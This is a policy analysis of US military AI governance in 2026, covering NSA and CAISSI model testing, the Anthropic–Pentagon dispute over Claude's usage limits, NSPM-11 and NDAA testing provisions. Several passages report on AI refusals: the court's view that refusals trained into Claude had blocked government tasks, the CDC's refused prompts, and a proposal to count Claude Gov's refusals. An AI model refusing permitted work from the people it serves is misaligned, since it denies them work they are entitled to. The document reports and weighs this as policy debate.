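The history shows that military competition need not lower safety standards, but it is less clear that joint testing lowers them. In the work NIST describes, TRAINS members measure what models can do, but don't decide how often a targeting aid may be wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West say that nobody has yet agreed on risk thresholds for AI, so their fear is that the military will accept more risk from AI than from other equipment.

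Executive Order 14409 supports part of their case, because the race with China did shorten the time for scrutiny. Trump cited the race when he rejected the draft with 90 days of access, and the version he signed had 30. But the reported pressure for the cut came from Sacks, who was worried about delays for AI companies, not from the defence agencies.

The order also gave an intelligence chief control of a threshold that neither the public nor the developers can examine. This threshold triggers a closer look at a model, whereas a threshold in Starr's sense defines an acceptable number of deaths. Starr's objection to leaving such choices to experts still partly applies.

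The pressure on CAISSI's independence has also come mainly from the White House. In April 2026 it removed the centre's newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause in publishing. A civilian centre that avoided working closely with the Pentagon would have been just as exposed to both decisions.

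### One agency sets the standard and applies it

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, published a more practical objection. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu complains that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the classified benchmark has a flaw, no outside expert can catch it. The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company the government turns down can't tell why.

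The NSA also uses these models, which creates a further problem. A high score on the benchmark marks a model as dangerous, but also as one the agency's own operators would like to have. The order requires that access come with suitable limits on use, but the public can't check what those limits are. The agency may still judge models honestly, but its judgments would be easier to trust if somebody else checked the results.

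Liu proposes that the DoD appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while cleared officials still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience working with the agencies concerned. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the label. Liu admits that outside assessment would take extra time and money but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under DoD contracts. Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

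Those contracts are also the weak point, because the research centres are independent of AI companies but the DoD, which includes the NSA, pays them. The Nimrod case showed that an independent adviser is of little use if it doesn't challenge its customer. CAISI could do some of the checking instead, since it belongs to another department and its agreements already allow classified tests. It would need far more money and a firmer legal position.

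Governments could be more open about testing without revealing the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publishing a simple screen, based on a model's computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether they are under review. The published criteria that Liu proposes would tell companies how to qualify for early access. Both proposals concern the threat a model poses before its release, so an army that later used the same model in a headquarters would still be checking that use itself.

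## Do the safeguards in commercial models survive a military contract?

Some safeguards survive. Safe behaviour trained into a model remains after an army buys it, but the developer can switch off its filters for a government customer, and a ministry can refuse a usage policy it dislikes. In 2026 the DoD cut off Anthropic, until then its main supplier of AI models for classified work, because the company insisted on two limits. A federal appeals court later accepted that the restrictions inside the company's models were part of the risk.

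### What happens to each safeguard

The fullest public account of a military version is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the DoD. It covers Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, which the DoD began using in March 2025. Other developers may do things differently.

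Safeguards added through *training* come with the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, such as respecting privacy and balancing helpfulness against harm. It has also blocked Claude from making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Training shapes the model's parameters, so undoing it requires retraining the model, not just removing a contract clause. A developer can do that for a government customer, and a ministry can retrain an open-weight model on its own.

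Filters change the most. The commercial version of Claude runs with separate safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

An army has good reason to want civilian filters removed, because they might stop its intelligence assistant from summarising a report about a nerve agent workshop. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial model. Claude refused some of the staff's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The drawback is that if a soldier asks the assistant how to make the nerve agent, only the model's training can stop it from answering, and the developer will never know that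 he asked.

The *usage policy* is just a promise by the customer. Anthropic can't enforce it technically and doesn't see how the DoD uses the model. By January 2026 the policy for the DoD was already looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides can drop any of these terms by signing a new contract.

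*Security* gets stricter. The DoD vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance, and the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it. Once a model is installed, it can't change and Anthropic can't access it. This keeps an update from invalidating the military's tests unnoticed, but it also means Anthropic can't fix problems quickly. If a civilian institute finds a new way to trick the model, Anthropic can adjust the filters around its commercial service, while the DoD has to wait for a new model and test it before using it.

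*Published test results* remain available, and a developer's legal duties to test and document a general-purpose model don't end when an army buys it. But the results may come from the commercial version with its filters on, which is a somewhat different product. Tests that an institute runs without the safeguards are probably a better guide to the military version. The DoD also evaluates each Claude model itself, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the model's answers with people's. Anthropic doesn't supervise these evaluations, so they are more independent than a supplier's own tests.

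### Two limits that Anthropic kept

In July 2025 the DoD awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to help develop AI agents for national security missions that the department did not specify (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

That autumn the DoD and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new portal for the whole department. The DoD told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every DoD contract for AI services include a similar clause. On 23 February xAI accepted "all lawful uses" for its model Grok on classified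 systems, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, a chronology from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the next day. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

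Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the DoD six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. But negotiations continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Emil Michael, the DoD's under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

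### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the DoD had used two different laws against it, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The cases are easy to confuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the appeals court's April order as undoing the California injunction, but that injunction concerned the designation made under the other law.

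| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the DoD may do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
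| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The California court found that the DoD had punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models after they were installed, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. The court found this hard to believe, because the government was then discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

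The appeals judges saw a risk in the safeguards. They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that a recent disagreement had left the DoD unsure whether Claude would work as needed in an overseas operation. They rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the DoD had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

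This reasoning could easily apply to other companies, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the result "troubling" and warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor might justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). That argument could easily apply to other companies too, because all of these models are unpredictable. If the ruling stands, a developer that hopes to sell to the military has a reason to train fewer restrictions into its models, or at least to tell the buyer exactly which restrictions they have.

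On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

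But a final victory would not bring back the two limits. Even the California court said the DoD was free to choose another vendor, and the department has done so. In September, Michael said about 90% of its classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he didn't say which model made fewer mistakes.

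He also made the fair point that the DoD's dependence on a single model would have been unwise with any supplier, because the lead among developers changes every few months.

### What the other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the break. The company says it asked the DoD to offer the same terms to other developers. The agreement's limits look like Anthropic's but are narrower.

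On surveillance, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause against "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", which also covers personal data that the government buys from companies. Because the clause is limited to "deliberate" surveillance, it doesn't obviously cover one of Amodei's earlier worries, that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

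On weapons, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* points out that this stays close to existing DoD policy and stops short of Anthropic's ban. But OpenAI's tools would run only on cloud networks, not on computers near the fighting. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a distant data centre, so this condition rules out some autonomous weapons, and the DoD can check it more easily than a promise about use. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

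On 1 May the DoD announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", a phrase that adds no limit to those already in law. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Miami Herald article described the agreements with OpenAI and Google as more important than those with the cloud companies, which only host the models, because the terms set with the model makers determine how the Pentagon can use the models. It mentioned lists of possible targets as one likely use of the models.

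GenAI.mil, which the DoD unveiled in December 2025, is a portal for more ordinary work by more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, and that the DoD's version of ChatGPT is for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Claude was also supposed to join the portal, but the dispute ended that plan.

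The clearance covers data security but not the models' error rate, which matters more as people come to rely on them. One official told Vincent he won't accept a product from his staff unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another complained that work that took four hours on government systems would take him 20 minutes at home with a Claude subscription he paid for himself.

### Who should decide?

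The government's case is about authority, since voters choose the president, he and his officials answer for how the forces fight, and nobody elected Amodei. After the April order, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

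The limits also raise a practical problem. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the DoD it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander can plan an operation that depends on such a call. Later, in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Amodei assured the DoD that the company had no objection, and the California court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, but the department's unease was understandable.

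Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the DoD that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. He wrote publicly that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He also offered to help the DoD move to another supplier. Manufacturers normally give this kind of warning. An engine maker may say that its engine will fail above a certain temperature, and no air force takes that as an attack on its authority. But the engine maker would produce test data, and the court's account of Amodei's emails mentions no error rate for Claude and no level of reliability that would be good enough.

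He made a different argument about surveillance, that AI makes new kinds possible which existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to keep to lawful uses offers little protection. The DoD said it did not intend to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons but would accept only the limits in US law.

The government has the better argument about who gives orders, since a private company should not have the last word on a military operation, but Anthropic has the better argument about the technology, because the system can hit the wrong vehicle even when the strike was lawfully ordered. The DoD lacked advice on reliability from someone who was not a vendor.

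### What developers can do earlier

A developer has the most influence over its model before any military is involved. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) examines what civilian developers can do at that stage. The study, written for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, drew on more than 200 experts from companies, universities, governments and international organisations.

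They recommend "responsible innovation", a set of practices that help researchers and developers find and reduce the risks in their own work, including risks they would not usually consider. They divide risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks (unintended effects on society at large). For the intelligence assistant, misuse might be a request for help with a weapon, and an accident might be a summary that leaves out a clinic. A structural risk might be that rival armies all make decisions faster because each has such an assistant, which leaves them less time to notice a false alarm.

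Boulanin and colleagues want large AI companies to be more open about how they assess risks, make it safer for outsiders to test their models, and support better test methods. They found smaller firms much less prepared, and many of these firms said that military or other harmful uses of their products were rarely a top concern. This matters for defence because a small firm may well make the specialised vision software used in a drone.

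This early work survives a military contract better than a usage policy does. If outside testers have measured how often a model confuses a tractor with a tank, the figure is available to every buyer, whatever the contract says. The September ruling counts against building restrictions into a model, which is one kind of early safeguard, but not against measuring and documenting what the model does.

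The study defines misuse as use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. This definition is a problem here because it can classify two uses differently even when they put people in the same danger. Putting Claude in an autonomous weapon would be misuse, but putting Grok in the same weapon might not be, because xAI has agreed to all lawful uses.

Boulanin and colleagues don't expect developers to solve the problem by themselves. They call it a collective action problem because a company that takes more care bears the burden alone, so governments have to set minimum standards for all. The Anthropic dispute, which became public a few months after they published, went much as they would have predicted, with Anthropic holding to its limits and its competitors taking over the work.

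Diplomats left a gap around the weaponisation of civilian AI. Negotiators on the UN's Global Digital Compact largely avoided the subject because military matters were outside their remit, while the forums on military AI concentrated on systems developed for the military.

### Would a public standard have carried more weight?

A civilian safety institute might have carried some weight on weapons, but none was a party to the dispute, and none appears among the members of a working group that the DoD plans to set up. OpenAI describes the group as made up of leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff.

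Suppose NIST had already published a method for measuring how often a general-purpose model picks the wrong target when weather, terrain or the enemy's behaviour changes, and had suggested a minimum score for use without human approval. The DoD could not have avoided the test by changing vendors, because Gemini and Grok would have faced it too. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would not have applied to an agency in the president's own administration. The department could still have chosen to field a model with a bad score, but it would have had to do so knowingly. The DoD's software rules of September 2026 would now give such a method a place in the department's procedures.

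There are good reasons to doubt that a NIST standard would have changed the outcome. It would have been voluntary, and in February the DoD was accepting only limits in law. NIST would have needed far more knowledge of weapons than its AI centre is likely to have. The White House had also shown that it could remove the centre's head within days, so a standard that seemed to favour Anthropic might not have lasted long.

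Testing Anthropic's products for undisclosed guardrails looks like a smaller but more realistic contribution. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, fear of such guardrails was part of the government's case. CAISSI staff with security clearances could have given Claude Gov several hundred realistic military requests and counted the refusals, much as EdgeRunner AI did with public models. The count would not have settled who has authority over military operations, but it would have given both courts better evidence about Claude Gov than the CDC's trouble with a different version and one executive's remark to a vendor.

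A technical standard would have helped much less with surveillance. Testers can measure how much personal data a model gathers beyond what its user asked for, but it is up to legislators to decide how much a government should be allowed to know about its citizens. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members want Congress to set rules for the DoD's use of AI.

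## How easily can voluntary adoption be reversed, and what could make it binding?

Voluntary adoption is easy to reverse. In June 2026 President Trump used a single sentence to withdraw the government-wide rules for national security uses of AI that his predecessor had issued less than two years earlier. Laws, contracts and regulators are harder to undo, but so far Congress has mostly told the DoD to write standards and report on them, and has left the content to the department.

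### One memorandum replaces another

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which gave a civilian body, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, a formal place in national security. He made the institute the government's main contact for developers willing to have their frontier models tested, and told it to seek early tests of at least two unreleased models.

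A companion framework covered the government's own use of AI. It prohibited some uses, such as taking people out of critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions and train the people who would run it, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

Trump's replacement is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it he rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

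| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI institute | Main contact for voluntary tests of frontier models | Not mentioned |
| Testing of the government's own AI | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | Methods to come from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Forbidden uses | A specific list | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
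| Suppliers' power over a system | No comparable rule | No supplier may be able to disable a system that troops depend on |

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains NIST. The Commerce Department's own mandate still requires NIST's AI centre to test models and coordinate with the DoD, but the centre no longer has a presidential instruction that other agencies had to respect.

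The repeal may have changed agencies' practices less than it changed the rules. Biden's framework gave agencies about six months to bring existing systems into line, with a deadline in April 2025, three months into the new administration. No agency seems to have published how many systems it tested or stopped because of the framework.

### What Trump asked of military AI

One of NSPM-11's four "pillars" is assurance, which requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". NSPM-11 calls for TEVV to back this up, but sets no pass mark for any of the four qualities. It defines a reliable system as one that can "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has almost the same definition, taken from an international standard, and the two documents' definitions of robustness are just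 as close. NSPM-11 therefore keeps the civilian vocabulary, even though it leaves out the civilian institute. The other two terms are closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Steerable means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllable means that they can monitor and correct it.

The same pillar bars any "commercial entity or adversary" from being able to disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction came three months after the DoD broke with Anthropic over the limits on Claude. It improves safety by ruling out unannounced updates. It plainly covers a remote off switch, but its effect on refusals trained into a model is less clear. A developer that disclosed the refusals before delivery and has no access to the model afterwards hardly has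 the power to disable anything, but a government lawyer could still argue that the refusals "degrade" the system.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies or subcontractors that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to the White House. The clause could serve safety, since reliability is one of the policies and a company whose drones kept misidentifying vehicles would be violating it. Given when Trump issued the memorandum, though, officials seem likelier to use the clause against a supplier that insists on limits.

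The instruction on governance gives civilian standards their best opening. Trump ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office to write a policy for AI in national security systems that should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as the M-25-21 memo. The same committee brought NIST's cybersecurity catalogue into defence. If the new policy copied M-25-21's requirements for high-impact AI, an American headquarters would have to test its intelligence assistant before deploying it and stop using it if it fell short. However, the instruction applies only "to the extent appropriate", so the committee and the budget office can leave out requirements they find inconvenient.

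Trump turned to the defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence for standard TEVV methods. They submit the methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who review them before any publication. The NSA has worked with CAISSI's testers and can borrow from them, but it isn't required to consult them.

### Which orders have they carried out?

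Trump set deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which expired on 3 September and 3 October 2026. By early December, the parts about faster adoption were much more visible than those about assurance.

The most important overdue document is an update of Directive 3000.09, the DoD's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior department officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Trump gave the department until 3 September to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never been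 on a fixed revision cycle.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending after Trump's order, and the department does not appear to have published one since. The governance policy and the test methods don't seem to be public either, though they may exist in classified form. Trump also ordered a classified annex. The faster purchase of models from several suppliers has visibly gone ahead, and ChatGPT and Grok joined the department's AI portal on 31 August. This difference is partly because a chatbot offered to three million users can't be kept secret.

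The direction of the update is hard to predict. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it may relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. A week after Trump signed, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a revision that compresses TEVV or leaves commanders less room for judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning about friendly fire and harm to civilians.

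The DoD has described its current directive as stricter than it is. In a statement to NOTUS, quoted in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive does not require manual control. A person can assess the area, launch the weapon and let it operate by itself. Because officials can misdescribe even a public directive, outsiders have little chance of judging a secret one.

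### Speed and the shrinking test office

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a team with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute, which include every civilian standard the department has adopted voluntarily.

Cuts to testing had begun earlier. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted the test results the armed services reported for their own weapons. The office oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports on them to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The services still test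 their own weapons, but an independent office with half the staff can check less of that testing. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Hegseth cut the office's staff even though Congress had written the office and its duties into law. The law did not specify how many people it should employ.

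The next test of priorities will be the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (Breaking Defense, 2026) cites a Senate staff member as saying that the Senate's version would give the new command some authority over testing. The people ordered to field drones quickly would then also have a say in whether those drones had passed.

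Rivalry is the usual justification. In NSPM-11 Trump complained that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". One answer would be to get those competitors to accept common limits, but the United States and China have shown less and less interest in that at the summits on responsible military AI. Both endorsed the first summit's call to action in 2023, only the United States endorsed the 2024 document, and neither endorsed the one in February 2026. Because none of these documents was binding, the United States could stop signing without having to withdraw from anything.

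Secrecy makes it easy to drop a standard, although it doesn't push anyone to do so. A programme office that quietly stops using a NIST test on a classified system will probably never have to explain itself in public.

### Would armed forces test anyway?

Soldiers have their own reasons to want reliable systems, whatever the president thinks of civilian standards. Commanders want to avoid accidents like those in the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board later found that the batteries had operated too automatically and that their crews had been trained to trust the software.

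This interest probably explains why reliability survived the change of memorandum. Reliability also has support from people who agree on little else. ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, praised NSPM-11's attention to testing in its statement *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. According to the same statement, Vice President JD Vance spoke publicly about the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons shortly before Trump signed the memorandum.

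But self-interest works best when a failure visibly hurts one's own side. If a friendly missile destroys an aircraft, there is an inquiry. If an AI assistant leaves a clinic out of a summary, the omission may lead to a strike on foreign civilians that nobody ever traces back to the assistant. Protections for outsiders are therefore easier to drop, and the specific list of forbidden uses was dropped in June 2026.

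Testing adds expense and delay right away, while an unreliable system may not embarrass anyone until the people who bought it have moved to other jobs. After the purchasing reforms of 1994, the DoD took about a decade to notice how much reliability work it had lost. The test office cuts suggest that DoD leaders are taking a similar risk.

### What Congress has already made law

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and according to Lawfare, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been part of these acts. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has four provisions that relate to standards and testing.

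| Section | What the DoD must do | Date | Civilian material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Write a common framework for assessing AI models, then assess its major AI systems | June 2027, then January 2028 | FedRAMP, the civilian government's cloud security programme |
| 1513 | Write security rules for AI and apply them to contractors | Progress report in June 2026 | NIST's Special Publication 800 series |
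| 1535 | Form a committee of senior officials to propose policy for advanced AI | Report by 31 January 2027 | None |
| 1061 | Tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of each waiver | None |

Section 1533 comes closest to a duty to test. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles, and the depth of an assessment should depend on the risk of the use. But the DoD sets the standards. In their analysis of the act for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds and did not define terms such as "governance structures". They accept some of this because numbers written into a statute go out of date and are hard to change.

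The timetable is harder to defend. The DoD has until January 2028 to finish its first required assessments, and by then suppliers will have replaced today's models several times. The drone command is supposed to be operating three months before that deadline.

The act also defines a major AI system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and leaves out systems still in research or testing. This definition covers a memo-writing tool with 50,000 users but not an intelligence assistant that 200 targeting staff use at one headquarters, although the assistant's mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues worry about this gap because the most powerful systems may go to small groups first.

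The DoD's central AI office, whose main job is to spread AI through the department, leads the work. Congress is the only outside enforcer. It gets a briefing after each milestone and can ask questions, hold hearings or withhold money, but enforcement depends on lawmakers using these powers. The DoD had to form the committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, and at the end of June there was still no public sign that it had. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked for a briefing on the plans in March. Lawmakers can also penalize individual officials for delay. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's draft for the following year restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

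Section 1061 requires the DoD to report waivers of Directive 3000.09, but a programme needs a waiver only to skip something the directive requires. If the update drops a review, programmes could skip it without a waiver, and the DoD could comply fully with Section 1061 without reporting this. An earlier act requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress would learn that the review was no longer required, but neither provision gives it the power to restore the requirement.

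### A contract clause that a court can enforce

Section 1513 looks narrower than Section 1533, but it may be harder to escape. The DoD must write a framework for protecting AI systems against threats such as insiders, poisoned training data and tampering. It must draw on NIST's publications, then amend its purchasing rules or do something similar so that the requirements bind companies that develop or host AI for the department.

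Once a civilian standard is part of a contract, people outside the ministry can help enforce it. Under the American False Claims Act, the government can sue a contractor that charges for work while falsely claiming to meet the contract's terms. An employee who knows about the fraud can start the case and receive a share of the money. A former Raytheon employee brought one such case. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met the security requirements in its defence contracts, which were based on NIST's controls.

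This is the closest thing in American law to a binding civilian standard for military suppliers that the Pentagon can't quietly stop enforcing. NIST only writes the documents and does not inspect suppliers.

The provision has three weaknesses. Congress told the DoD to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Basumallik and colleagues expect a department that believes "speed wins" to give more weight to the drawbacks. The DoD has also suspended the outside assessments that would have shown whether contractors meet the existing cybersecurity standard, so exposing violations depends more on whistleblowers. Finally, the provision covers only security, not whether a model's answers are right.

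### The Senate committee tries to write the rules itself

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further. Its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027 would put the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and, for the first time, spell out much of what it requires. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft also sets criteria for TEVV and makes the existing review process a legal requirement.

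The committee added a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, similar to those long used in aviation. The repository could improve reliability more than any definition of judgement, because a unit whose drone nearly hit the wrong truck could warn every other unit that flies the same drone. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

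Much of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI, so it was not trying to slow military AI down. It approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

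Most of the enforcement of these rules would fall to the operational test office, which Hegseth cut in half. The office would have to make sure that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Published accounts of the draft describe no role for NIST, so the Senate's rules would make military testing more binding but would not increase civilian involvement in it.

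The House committee's version is less detailed. It would give the DoD a year to update its policy and leave most of the content to the department, although the policy would have to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. But it goes further in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House text would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change". The current directive probably doesn't cover an intelligence assistant, because it isn't a weapon. The House text might cover one if staff used it to choose targets. The committee would also have the department write a framework for deploying new models rapidly. ARI complained that a draft of the bill still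 lacked clear standards for how the military tests and deploys advanced AI.

Negotiators from both chambers released a common text on 8 December 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). It was not yet law, and Myers (2026) still called it a draft a day later in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*.

It is not clear how much of the Senate's AI framework the negotiators kept. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows none of it in the title on research and testing. It could be in a later title, where the House committee had put its own provision on autonomy. The research and testing title has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, the availability of the office's annual reports, and a shared repository for test and evaluation.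 These could help the office, but they don't replace the staff it lost.

The same title has a section that would bar trainee pilots from flying the Air Force's T-7 jet until testing and corrective action are complete. Congress can therefore write a ban on use before testing into law when it distrusts a particular machine, and it could do the same for an AI system.

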